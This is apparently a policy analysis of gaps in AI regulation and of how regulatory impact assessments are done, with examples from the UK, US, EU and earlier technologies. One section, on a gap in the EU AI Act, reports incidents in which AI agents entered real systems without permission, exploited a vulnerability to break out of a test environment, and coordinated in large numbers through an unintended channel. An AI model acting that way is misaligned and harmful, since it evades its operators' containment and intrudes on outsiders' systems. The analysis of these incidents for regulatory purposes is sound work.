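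Some cases are mixed, and an official who recorded only "regulator under-resourced" would miss part of the problem. Stephenson described an attempt by the tax authority to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. Some, for instance, had flown out and returned through Dublin and across the Irish land border, which the data did not show. More money would help the EHRC look for discrimination in such a system. But if the errors affected all claimants alike, discrimination law would not help them, and they would have to rely on data protection law or the benefit appeals system.

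The Joint Committee on Human Rights treated these problems separately in its September report. The contents page shows that the chapter on existing protections has separate headings for the limits of regulators' action, their resources and their technical expertise.

### What independent lawyers add

A lawyer with no stake in the answer can correct a regulator that overstates or understates its powers. Malcolm told the committee that organisations must consult the ICO before some high-risk processing but that it has "no veto as such". He was right that data protection law has no system of product approval, but the ICO can issue an enforcement notice that bans unlawful processing. It therefore has a limited power to stop some AI systems, though that power does not help against a model whose danger has nothing to do with personal data.

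The same hearing shows how an unanswered question can be mistaken for a gap in the law. Alex Sobel asked whether anyone in Britain regulates technology that infers people's emotions from biometric data, but he asked about AI agents in the same question, and Malcolm answered only the part about agents. Data protection law does apply whenever such software processes information about an identifiable person. But its stricter rules for biometric data apply only where the purpose is to identify somebody, so they may not cover software that infers the mood of an employee the company already knows. That gap is narrower than a complete lack of regulation, and an amendment might close it.

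Ministers can overstate the law's coverage too. When Narayan listed the laws that AI developers must obey, he included the Human Rights Act. Chakrabarti pointed out that this Act binds only public authorities. It therefore doesn't bind a private company that uses AI on its customers, unless the company is performing a public function. The Equality Act and data protection law may still apply.

The usual error in legal analysis is to treat a possible case as a common one. A good lawyer can construct many situations like the Law Commission's, in which nobody is liable, without showing that any of them has happened or that real victims have gone uncompensated. Where the law is unsettled, a company or campaign group that pays for a legal opinion usually wants a particular answer. Officials should also ask for the best opposing argument, and then look for actual claims that failed.

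### The parliamentary inquiry

An inquiry lets politicians press a witness who would rather be vague. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records Narayan's appearance on 25 February 2026. Chi Onwurah, a visiting MP, recalled that a Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, and she asked whether it was finished. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps were, and that the government had instead examined particular harms.

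His example was online safety, where officials had found one possible gap. The Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither search the internet live nor connect users with one another, so the government was seeking a power in its Crime and Policing Bill to cover them. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked their own law. Online safety was the only field he described in detail, so we can infer very little from this example about how many gaps exist elsewhere.

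Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. Narayan mentioned the conditions that data protection law places on automated decisions, and said most other regimes check compliance after release. He thought the AI Security Institute's work with developers before release balanced this, and saw no reason so far to give the institute statutory powers.

Britain has no general system for approving AI models before release. Campaigners who want a new regulator, regulators who might lose work to it and a minister defending the existing arrangements all gave much the same account of this. Officials can treat a finding as well established when witnesses with such different interests agree on it.

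The committee's report of 14 September went much further. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations. The committee called the law "patchy and confused". It proposed requiring advance approval for high-risk systems and requiring everyone in the supply chain to take care to prevent harm, in proportion to their role. It also proposed banning very powerful systems, including artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm.

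The evidence supports some of these proposals better than others. The committee covers human rights, and the harms in its summary include sexual deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners, unjustified disciplinary flags against workers and face scanning in public. These harms are good reasons to improve transparency and redress, but they have little bearing on whether Parliament should ban superintelligence, which would need different evidence.

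The evidence an inquiry collects also depends on who chooses to give it. People who write to a parliamentary committee generally want something from it, and its members have views as well. The day before the regulators' hearing, Sobel signed a letter calling for regulation that would ensure "safety by design at launch". Chakrabarti told the witnesses that she saw a direct analogy between AI and medicines before asking what they thought. The committee's conclusions may still be right, but an official should go back to the testimony behind each one and see who gave it.

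Outside witnesses had doubted early on that the government's plans would fill the gaps. One told the committee in October 2025, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that ministers had described their promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. Ministers had promised it in the King's Speech of July 2024, but two years later it had not appeared.

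The government's language has shifted since February. Two days after the committee reported, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". Any new measures would have to rest on evidence and address identified risks. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the full range of interventions was still under consideration. In his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

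The formal reply was due on 14 November but had still not appeared when campaigners wrote to the prime minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage risk. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million from the Budget for testing advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It does not announce an AI bill. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing. These measures mostly address a lack of resources, although the inquiry's best-supported finding was about a missing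 power.

### An American power in use

Officials learn most about a power when a government uses it. In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 8 June, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

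Four days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The order did not require a licence, which is permission that a company must have before it acts. But a company that has just watched the government take a rival's best products off the market has a strong reason to seek officials' consent before releasing its own. The "voluntary" process then works like licensing, because a company that ignores it may lose its product. OpenAI's decision to hold back is consistent with this, but does not prove that it held back because it feared the same treatment.

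The episode shows that existing American law, through export controls, can keep a dangerous model off the market. An analyst who assumed that export controls only cover shipments of goods would have missed the most forceful power the government had. Neither California's law nor New York's authorises anything so direct.

Still, the intervention in June did not create a general duty for developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, or a public safety standard they could meet. Conner noted in October that the government had not published the framework, which left outsiders unsure which models it covered. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Another administration might never use the power to intervene. Anthropic's compliance also does not show whether a court would have upheld the government's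 action.

The power is also much weaker against models whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Anthropic can switch off access to its models because customers use them over the internet. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. It is also unclear whether weights are a form of speech, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they are.

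Real cases therefore make it easy to generalise too much from one success. The government chose whom to target and when, and it chose an American company that could obey within hours. The same order might have achieved nothing against a foreign developer, or against a model already on thousands of private computers. A failure can also mislead, since a regulator may lose because it prepared its case badly.

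### A gap in the EU's AI law

Europe has a law written specifically for AI, and events in the summer of 2026 exposed a possible gap in it. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described the events to the British Parliament on 7 September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's own AI Security Institute had all reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended during testing or development. Some agents reached real computer systems they were not supposed to enter. One exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel nobody had meant to give them.

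Narayan said that established security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also said that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards. Those standards tell an organisation how to defend itself, but the place where the agents were running lacked adequate containment.

The EU AI Act may not require companies to contain the tests. Its rules on systemic risk include duties to maintain adequate cyber security and report serious incidents, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in October that some lawyers think this exclusion puts the tests beyond the Act's reach (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On their reading, a company still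 experimenting with an unreleased model owes none of these duties, even if the model breaks into somebody else's computers during the experiment.

There are at least two replies. One is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that has entered a real company's network is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a planned trial, such as letting a few hospitals try a diagnostic tool, much better than it fits an escape.

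The second reply is stronger but covers fewer cases. If the model in the test was already on the European market, its provider had continuing duties to manage the model's risks, and it is hard to see why a further test should suspend them. The result would then depend on whether each company had already released the model it was testing. A company could be liable if a model it released last month escaped, but not covered by the Act if a model due for release next month escaped in the same way, even though the newer model may well be more capable.

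Article 2(8) also requires excluded research to comply with other EU law. The EU's directive on attacks against information systems, the most obvious computer crime law to apply, is aimed at intentional intrusion. If an agent broke out against its developer's wishes, the developer did not intend to hack anyone. The victims might sue for damages if they discover what happened and can trace the agent to its operator.

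The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 4 December 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that day that the Commission planned to open them against both companies as soon as that month.

The exemption made sense if a model could do no harm until someone supplied it to users. But agents that can act on the internet can now do damage during testing. In Bennett Moses's scheme this is a targeting problem, because a clause meant to protect harmless research may also protect research that injures outsiders. California's law is far weaker in most respects, but it handles this problem better because its reporting duties also cover developers' internal use of their models.

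AI-specific law can have gaps too, so officials should check a new AI statute the same way they check the older laws it supplements, starting with its exemptions. Here the remedy might be as modest as Commission guidance that the research exemption ends when an agent leaves the test environment, although only the courts could settle whether that reading is correct. A formal investigation would give them an opportunity to do so, because the companies could raise the exemption in their defence.

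## How a regulatory impact assessment is done

Once officials have shown that a gap is real, they can begin a regulatory impact assessment. The steps are much the same in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia, and a choice at any of them can reverse the result. Officials define the problem, set the baseline, list options and estimate what each would cost and achieve. They discount future effects to their present value, consult the public and send the assessment to a reviewer. The process is also supposed to include a check, some years later, of what the rule did.

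Suppose a government is considering a rule that developers must test every advanced AI model, before release, for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

### The problem, the baseline and the options

The analyst has to explain what is wrong and why it will not correct itself. For example, a developer pays the full cost of testing, while other people would suffer nearly all of any harm, so developers may test less than the public would want. Writing only that no law requires testing is not enough, because that restates the proposed remedy. Developers also fear for their reputations, so they may already test enough, and a reviewer should ask for evidence of how much they test.

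The same evidence determines the baseline. Say there are ten developers and the test costs each of them $5 million a year. If none would test without the rule, the rule costs them $50 million a year. If six already test because the EU AI Act requires it, the rule adds only $20 million a year, and only the other four developers' models become safer. An analyst who wants the rule to look good could count the cost for four developers and the benefit for ten, so a reviewer should check that the study uses the same baseline throughout.

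A baseline is also a forecast of what would happen without a new rule. If next year's models will be more dangerous, a forecast based only on past incidents will underestimate the harm. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) welcomed a 2023 US proposal partly because it could lead analysts to include likely technological developments, and the harms they cause, in the baseline.

American agencies must also choose a baseline when they carry out a new statute. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, told them to measure mainly against conditions before the statute. The agency's study then includes the cost of everything Congress ordered, even the parts the agency had to include. The agency may add a second baseline to isolate the effects of its own decisions.

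The government then lists its options. For the testing rule, it could do nothing, publish guidance on how to test, give an existing regulator more money, amend a current law or pass a new one. A reviewer should look for the option of more money in particular, because a ministry that wants a new statute has little reason to include it. The reviewer should also look for decoys, which are options so weak or so strict that they make the preferred option look sensible.

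The European Commission's 2021 assessment of its proposed AI Act compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, one law for high-risk AI, the same law with voluntary codes for all other AI, and mandatory requirements for all AI. The Commission chose the law with voluntary codes. The strictest option would have put a spam filter under the same requirements as software that sorts job applicants, so its rejection was only weak evidence for the chosen law, and the comparison with sector rules was a more serious test.

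### Costs and benefits

The direct costs of the testing rule are staff, computing time and outside experts. Delay may cost more, because customers can't use a good model while the developer tests it. The government also pays for enforcement. Companies know their own costs best, but they have a reason to overstate them, so a reviewer should check whether any of the figures come from another source.

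The benefit of a rule is the harm it prevents. An analyst can estimate it by multiplying the chance of the harm without the rule, the size of the harm and the share of the risk that the rule would remove. Analysts can easily set that share too high by assuming that a company that runs a test will also act on the result.

Agencies put deaths and dollars in the same sum by using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount they count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small cuts in risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a value of about $11.7 million until January 2026, when it stopped using any figure, according to the New York Law Journal (2026). A rule that would prevent ten deaths a year had a benefit of about $117 million a year at the old value, but without a value, preventing those deaths adds nothing to the EPA's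 total.

The article describes this as valuing a life at zero. That is close to the truth in practice, because ministers and journalists quote the total far more often than the paragraphs that qualify it. The agency could answer that officials may still consider an effect they have not priced.

After totalling each option's costs and benefits, officials compare the options. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a question-and-answer guide from the White House budget office (OMB), advises agencies to emphasise net benefits, meaning benefits minus costs, over the ratio of benefits to costs. Suppose guidance would cost $1 million and bring benefits of $10 million, while a new law would cost $100 million and bring $300 million. The guidance has the better ratio, ten to one against three to one, but the law has net benefits of $200 million against the guidance's $9 million.

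### Discounting

Money today is worth more than the same amount in thirty years, because its owner can invest it and because people generally prefer to have things sooner. Analysts therefore *discount* later effects by a percentage for each year until they occur. They calculate the present value of a future sum by dividing it by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the annual discount rate and *n* is the number of years.

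Suppose a rule would prevent $1 billion of harm 30 years from now. That benefit is worth about $131 million today at a 7% discount rate ($1 billion divided by 7.61) and about $552 million at 2% ($1 billion divided by 1.81). If the rule costs $300 million now, its cost exceeds its benefit at 7% but not at 2%, even though the assumptions about AI are the same. A reviewer should ask for results at more than one rate and treat the conclusion as weak if it changes with the rate.

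The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising policies, has long used a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years. This is the sum of three parts: 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of catastrophe, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and so value an extra pound less. An earlier edition, quoted by LawAI, defined the catastrophe as an event "so devastating that all returns from policies, programmes or projects are eliminated".

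The higher the risk of catastrophe, the higher the Green Book's discount rate and the less a future benefit counts. This is the opposite of the risk aversion that LawAI admires in the approach. Taken literally, a 1% annual risk means a 26% chance of such an event within 30 years. The Green Book also treats the risk as fixed, so a rule that made catastrophe less likely would not change the discount rate, and the analyst would have to count the reduced risk separately as a benefit.

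LawAI also proposed a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm, arguing that discounting assumes people can invest a resource and end up with more of it, which is impossible once the resource is permanently lost. This is a sound objection to discounting an extinct species as if it were money. But at a zero rate, a benefit of one dollar a year forever has infinite value and would justify a rule at any cost. A low rate that falls over time avoids this problem as long as it stays above zero.

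### Consultation, review and a later check

Consultation lets people who know more than the ministry correct its estimates. It needs to happen before the ministry chooses an option, and the analyst has to seek out people who would not come forward. Developers will respond to a proposal on model testing, but public health agencies may not think an AI rule concerns them unless somebody asks, and future victims of an epidemic can't respond at all.

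A reviewer outside the ministry then checks the study. Graham and Noe (2026) argue that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House review office, gains expertise by reviewing analyses from many agencies. President Trump has extended its review to independent agencies, which were previously exempt. In the EU, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, Parliament and the Council's working groups all examine the Commission's assessments, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank.

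A reviewer's approval means that the study is good enough, not that the policy is good. The approval may also apply to an earlier draft. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / 28th regime* (2026), a positive opinion on a plan for EU-wide company law, warns that the final assessment may differ from the draft it examined. A careful reader compares the final assessment with that draft and checks whether the ministry dealt with the reviewer's criticisms.

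Governments most easily neglect the last step, planning how the rule will be evaluated. An evaluator in five years will need to know how many models failed the test and what their developers did next, so the rule has to require companies to keep those records from the start. Many British regulations that affect business require a review within five years. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that, which is slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months.

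### The four systems in December 2026

| | Main rules | Reviewer and its influence | Discount rate | $1 billion in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 12866 (1993); Circular A-4 (2003 version) | OIRA can send a rule back to the agency | 3% and 7% | $412 million and $131 million |
| European Union | Better Regulation guidelines and toolbox, which the Commission began revising in 2026 | Regulatory Scrutiny Board; a negative opinion normally sends the study back for revision | 3% | $412 million |
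| United Kingdom | Green Book; Better Regulation Framework (2023) | Regulatory Policy Committee publishes a judgement on whether the study is fit for purpose | 3.5%, lower after 30 years | $356 million |
| Australia | Guide to Policy Impact Analysis | Office of Impact Analysis grades the study, from insufficient to exemplary | 7%, tested at 3% and 10% | $131 million (range $57 million to $412 million) |

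Many descriptions of the American system are out of date because they rely on the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the White House manual for these studies. That edition dropped the 7% discount rate and, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, set a default of 2% for effects up to 2079, falling in stages to 1.1% for effects after 2163. It also let agencies account for risk aversion.

The 2023 edition of Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) dates the revocation to February, so the 2023 edition applied to most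 final rules for only a few weeks.

In Europe, EPICENTER's *Speed Over Substance* (2026) describes guidelines that cover the whole process, from assessment and consultation to scrutiny and evaluation. The Commission had committed to assessing every initiative likely to have significant effects, but on 28 April 2026 it presented a reform of this system. The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that only "major" new laws and "substantial revisions" now need a full assessment with an opinion from the board. The detailed guidelines were still being revised in the summer, according to the EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026).

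Under Britain's 2023 framework, the Regulatory Policy Committee reviews mainly proposals that would cost or save business more than £10 million a year. An AI testing rule for a handful of developers might fall below that threshold and still matter a great deal to public safety. LawAI raised the same problem in the United States, where it asked for full review of any rule that might affect catastrophic risk, however small the rule's economic effect.

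Australia organises its regulatory impact assessments around seven questions, from what the problem is to how the government will evaluate its choice. The Office of Impact Analysis judges whether the ministry has answered them properly and leaves ministers to judge the merits of the policy.

### America's regulatory budget

Under Trump's January 2025 order, an American agency must also identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever it proposes a new one. In the 2025 fiscal year, each agency's repeals had to save much more than its new rules cost. From 2026, each agency gets an annual limit on the costs it may add. The limit can be negative, in which case the agency must reduce total costs.

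Under Clark's guidance, Executive Order 12866 still applies, so agencies may regulate only if the benefits justify the costs. But benefits do not count towards the budget. If the imaginary testing rule costs $20 million a year, the agency must offset that with equal savings, however many deaths the rule would prevent.

OIRA uses a 7% rate for this accounting and assumes that rules are permanent unless an agency shows otherwise. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives the example of a permanent rule whose costs of $200 million a year have a present value of $2.9 billion. An agency that saves $200 million once by delaying a different requirement for a year is credited with only $14 million a year. On this basis, the testing rule would count as a cost of about $286 million. The method is reasonable for its purpose, since a one-year saving shouldn't cancel out a permanent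 cost.

Clark sets narrow conditions for the order's national security exemption, which a rule against AI-assisted biological weapons seems to fit. The agency's analysis must show that better security is the rule's main direct benefit. For a binding rule, OIRA must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public notice and comment. An ordinary testing rule that went through consultation would probably fail the second condition. For emergency rules and rules that Congress has ordered by a fixed date, agencies usually get only more time to find offsets.

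OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones, or 129 to one. Its *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* puts the savings at $211.8 billion. The 129-to-one ratio includes deregulatory actions of any size but only significant new rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting — or is it?* (2026) counted only significant rules on both sides for the first half of 2026 and found 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory, about two to one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) examines how much of the savings comes from real deregulation and how much from housekeeping.

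OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projects savings of $1.5 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year. The American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) reports that agencies had reached about $1.1 trillion by July, much of it from a single rule.

Such totals can hide a net loss. When the EPA repealed greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, Trump and the agency's head announced $1.3 trillion in savings. According to the New York Law Journal article, they did not mention $1.44 trillion in costs, which would leave the country $140 billion worse off. Clark's accounting rules allow a repeal like this to score well because they count the fuel an efficiency rule saves as a benefit of the rule. When an agency repeals the rule, the lost fuel savings therefore do not reduce the figure in the budget.

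Some of the strongest criticism comes from economists who generally favour lighter regulation. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, object that the administration tells agencies to choose which rules to repeal by whether a statute requires them, regardless of the rules' benefits and costs. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) criticises a White House memo that excuses agencies from quantifying certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". Agencies must still formally compare costs with benefits, but an agency that wants to repeal a rule now has much less reason to do it well.

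### The EU AI Act's assessment

The Commission's 2021 study estimated that an average high-risk AI system would sell for about €170,000. Meeting the proposed requirements would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or roughly 4% of the price. Verification might add €3,000 to €7,500. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the use required it. Over five years, that oversight would cost €25,000 to €40,000, considerably more than the supplier's share, although people usually quote the supplier's figure.

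Whether these costs were realistic depended largely on the baseline, meaning what a supplier already had in place. A supplier also needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for building and checking its products. The Commission's consultants estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, included that cost when it warned in 2021 that a small firm might pay up to €400,000. A medical device maker that already has such a system would pay far less, while a start-up selling its first hiring tool might well pay close to the higher figure, and an average doesn't show this difference.

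The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first draft a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. The Commission revised the study substantially, and the board gave a positive opinion in March 2021, a month before the Commission published its proposal.

Neither opinion covered the rules that now matter most for advanced AI. The 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added them in negotiations that ended in December 2023. Under a 2016 agreement, each institution decides whether it is "appropriate and necessary" to assess the impact of its own substantial amendments. The Council's position of December 2022 would have required a detailed impact assessment before any requirements applied to general-purpose AI, but the final Act imposed the duties without that step.

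Neither institution appears to have published an assessment of the final rules on general-purpose models, including the threshold of 10^25 operations. The often-quoted figure of €6,000 to €7,000 therefore doesn't measure what a leading developer pays to comply. Nobody estimated in advance how much risk those rules would remove. The rules may still be worth far more than they cost, but the 2021 study provides no evidence of that.

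### California's rules on automated decisions

In 2024, California's privacy agency proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. In its economic study, the agency estimated that the rules would directly cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, including $834 million for the part on automated decisions.

The study also projected benefits of $1.5 billion in the first year, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. These came from reductions in cybercrime, which have little to do with automated decisions such as rejecting a job applicant. Because the agency put several rules in one package, it was easy to overlook that the study gave a dollar figure for the costs of the rules on automated decisions but not for their benefits. A reviewer should ask for the costs and benefits of each part separately.

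After heavy criticism from business, the agency narrowed the rules in May 2025. The first draft had covered software that substantially helped a person to decide, but the new one covered only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The agency also removed behavioural advertising and the training of AI systems from the automated-decision rules. Its staff now expected these rules to cost $143 million in the first year, down 83%, and the whole package to cost about $1.2 billion. They predicted that 90% of the businesses originally covered by the automated-decision rules would no longer have to comply. The agency adopted the package that July, and businesses must comply with the automated-decision rules from January 2027.

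The cost estimate fell mainly because the revised rules cover less. If nine-tenths of the businesses are no longer covered and the total cost falls by 83%, the average cost for each remaining business rises by about 70%. The revised rules also protect people less, since software may fall outside them if a manager glances at its score before rejecting an applicant. The agency didn't measure how much protection people lost, so the lower estimate doesn't show whether the revised rules are better value.

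### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules and amend data protection law, among other things. It expected the package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Commission published a staff working document with its analysis but no full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted and technical.

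Digital rights groups disputed that description. The package would narrow what counts as personal data and make it easier for companies to train AI on such data. These changes affect people's rights, and an estimate of administrative savings leaves out the resulting loss of rights. The Commission had a better reason to rush the changes to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, the technical standards companies needed were late, and a full assessment might have finished after the deadline. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of personal data, which had no deadline.

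The Omnibus was one of many recent proposals made without an impact assessment. The European Parliament's research service, cited by the environmental law charity ClientEarth (2026), counted 80 legislative proposals since December 2024, of which only 18 came with an impact assessment. Another 25 had or were due to get a staff working document instead, and the remaining 37 had neither.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, regards the Better Regulation rules as expressing constitutional principles that bind the Commission. In November 2025, after three complaints, she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared earlier proposals that it had treated as urgent, on subjects including corporate sustainability and farming. Her findings do not settle whether the Digital Omnibus needed a full assessment, but they weaken the claim that urgency alone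 excuses the lack of one.

The reform of April 2026 may make such disputes harder to win. Verfassungsblog argues that it turns the Commission's recent practice into a template. Civic Space Watch's *EU* (2026) objects to broad and unclear exemptions for urgent proposals. More than 60 organisations and academics protested in June, and the Commission answered them point by point, according to The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026). The reform's effect will depend largely on how the revised guidelines define a "targeted" change. If postponing or narrowing a law counts as targeted regardless of the protection it removes, the Commission will need only a short study to remove a duty on AI developers, even though it must produce a full one to impose it.

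## How earlier reviews of new technologies turned out

Officials who conclude that existing law covers a new technology are partly making a prediction, because the technology keeps changing after they report. Governments reached such conclusions about genetic engineering, nanotechnology, financial derivatives, electronic signatures and automated cars, and enough time has passed to judge most of those conclusions. Economists have also compared the forecasts in old impact assessments with what happened.

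### Genetic engineering

In the spring of 1984 the White House formed a working group to decide whether the laws for products of traditional breeding and fermentation were adequate for products of genetic engineering. Engineered microbes caused particular concern, since some might reproduce and spread after release. The group concluded in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) that existing laws were mostly adequate. Certain microbial products needed extra requirements, but agencies could impose them under existing statutes.

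The group gave two main reasons for relying on existing laws. First, they could protect the public sooner, and give companies more certainty, than a statute Congress had not yet written. Second, a single biotechnology law looked impractical because genetic engineering would produce foods, drugs, pesticides and crops, which different agencies already regulated. The group expected the arrangement to evolve and accepted that Congress might have to change the law later.

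Some lawyers were unconvinced, including Fogleman (1987), who objected in *Regulating Science* that Congress had designed these laws for finished products, not scientific research. Two years later the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, saw no need for new legislation to coordinate the agencies, but it recommended a survey of whether their powers were adequate and whether some of the regulation was unnecessary.

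The weak point was the Department of Agriculture's power over crops, which came from laws against plant pests. Under its 1987 rules, the department reviewed an engineered plant if the developer had used a plant pest to make it or had left a pest's DNA in it. This covered most early engineered crops, because developers commonly inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. Later, they could instead use gene guns, which fire DNA-coated particles into cells, or edit the plant's own genes. A crop made either way could escape review even if it had the same new trait as one that needed a permit.

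*Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (National Academies, 2017) reports that scientists had pointed out this possible gap as early as 2000, and that from 2011 a growing number of crops fell outside the department's jurisdiction. Developers could ask the department whether the rules covered their plant. In its replies, the department often recommended steps to ensure that no pest DNA remained in the final product. This was a fair reading of the rules, but the presence of pest DNA is a poor indicator of whether a plant is dangerous.

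The 1986 plan let the EPA use its powers over toxic substances as a "back-stop" for any engineered organism that no other law covered. By 2017 the agency had never done so, and the National Academies could not tell whether it lacked the resources or doubted its authority.

In January 2017 the US government updated its framework for regulating biotechnology. The EPA's *Update to the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* describes the result as the first comprehensive summary in 30 years of the agencies' roles. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, complained in *2017 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology Released* (2017) that officials had clarified which agency did what without assessing where the law fell short.

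The National Academies' committee came closer to such an assessment. It found the framework flexible enough to cover a wide range of products, but noted that an agency could have jurisdiction over a product without having the tools to regulate it. For example, an agency might have to prove a product unsafe without being able to make the developer produce the evidence. Almost none of the statutes gave agencies adequate powers to monitor products already on the market. The National Academies wrote in their summary that the coming wave of products could "critically stress" the agencies. ITIF, a Washington think tank, replied in *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) that the agencies were more ready than the National Academies thought.

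The department tried to fix its rules in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the new rules exempted some plants that breeders could have produced conventionally and introduced a risk-based review for the rest. A federal court struck down the new rules on 2 December 2024 (APHIS 2024), and the pre-2020 rules came back into force.

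In a May 2026 request for information, quoted by Bergeson & Campbell, the agency conceded that its rules "do not take clear notice" of advances since the late 1980s. It also reported that, in its experience, engineered plants and microbes had not posed a materially different set of risks. The National Academies had found in 2017 that agencies had successfully managed most risks case by case.

The law's coverage of crops shrank, but nobody has shown that serious harm followed. If the crops it no longer covers are no more dangerous than ordinary ones, their exclusion is not a gap in the sense used here, because there is no extra harm to prevent. The agency's experience is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from the plants the agency evaluated. The agency required no testing before sale for plants it had decided were outside its rules.

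### Nanomaterials in Australia and Europe

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where a chemical may behave differently than it usually does. In 2007 Karinne Ludlow, Diana Bowman and Graeme Hodge of Monash University reviewed whether Australian federal regulation could handle them. The chemicals regulator later reprinted their findings in *Proposal for Regulatory Reform of Industrial Nanomaterials* (2009).

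The reviewers found the regulatory frameworks "generally well suited" to managing the risks of nanomaterials. Australia's medicines regulator later reached a similar conclusion about AI. The reviewers used the law's protection against conventional products as their standard, and they found no framework that generally failed to apply just because a product contained nanomaterials. Their remit did not cover whether nanomaterials were dangerous enough to need more protection than conventional products.

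Despite that reassuring headline, the review listed six sources of gaps. It identified the legal distinction between "new" and "existing" chemicals as possibly the most significant. If the nanoscale form of a listed chemical counts as the same chemical, its maker may not need to have it assessed. Weight thresholds were another source of gaps, because companies made nanomaterials in amounts so small that the rules might never apply.

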